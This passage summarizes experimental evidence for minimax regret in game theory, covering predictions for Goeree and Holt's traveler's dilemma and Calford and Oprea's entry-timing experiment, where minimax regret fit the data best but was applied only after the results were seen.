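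Regret minimization requires no probabilities or fitted parameters. In Goeree and Holt's version of the traveler's dilemma, Halpern and Pass's iterated form predicts a claim of 291 when R is 5 and 180 when R is 180, close to what most people claimed.

Calford and Ryan Oprea found further support for minimax regret in a game in which two players decide when to enter. In some treatments, the software froze the clock when one player entered, so that the other could respond without delay. In others, reaction times mattered and the speed of the game varied. Approximate equilibrium predicted the direction in which behavior changed across treatments, but it allowed many outcomes in most of them. Minimax regret described the data best, though Calford and Oprea applied it only after seeing the results.
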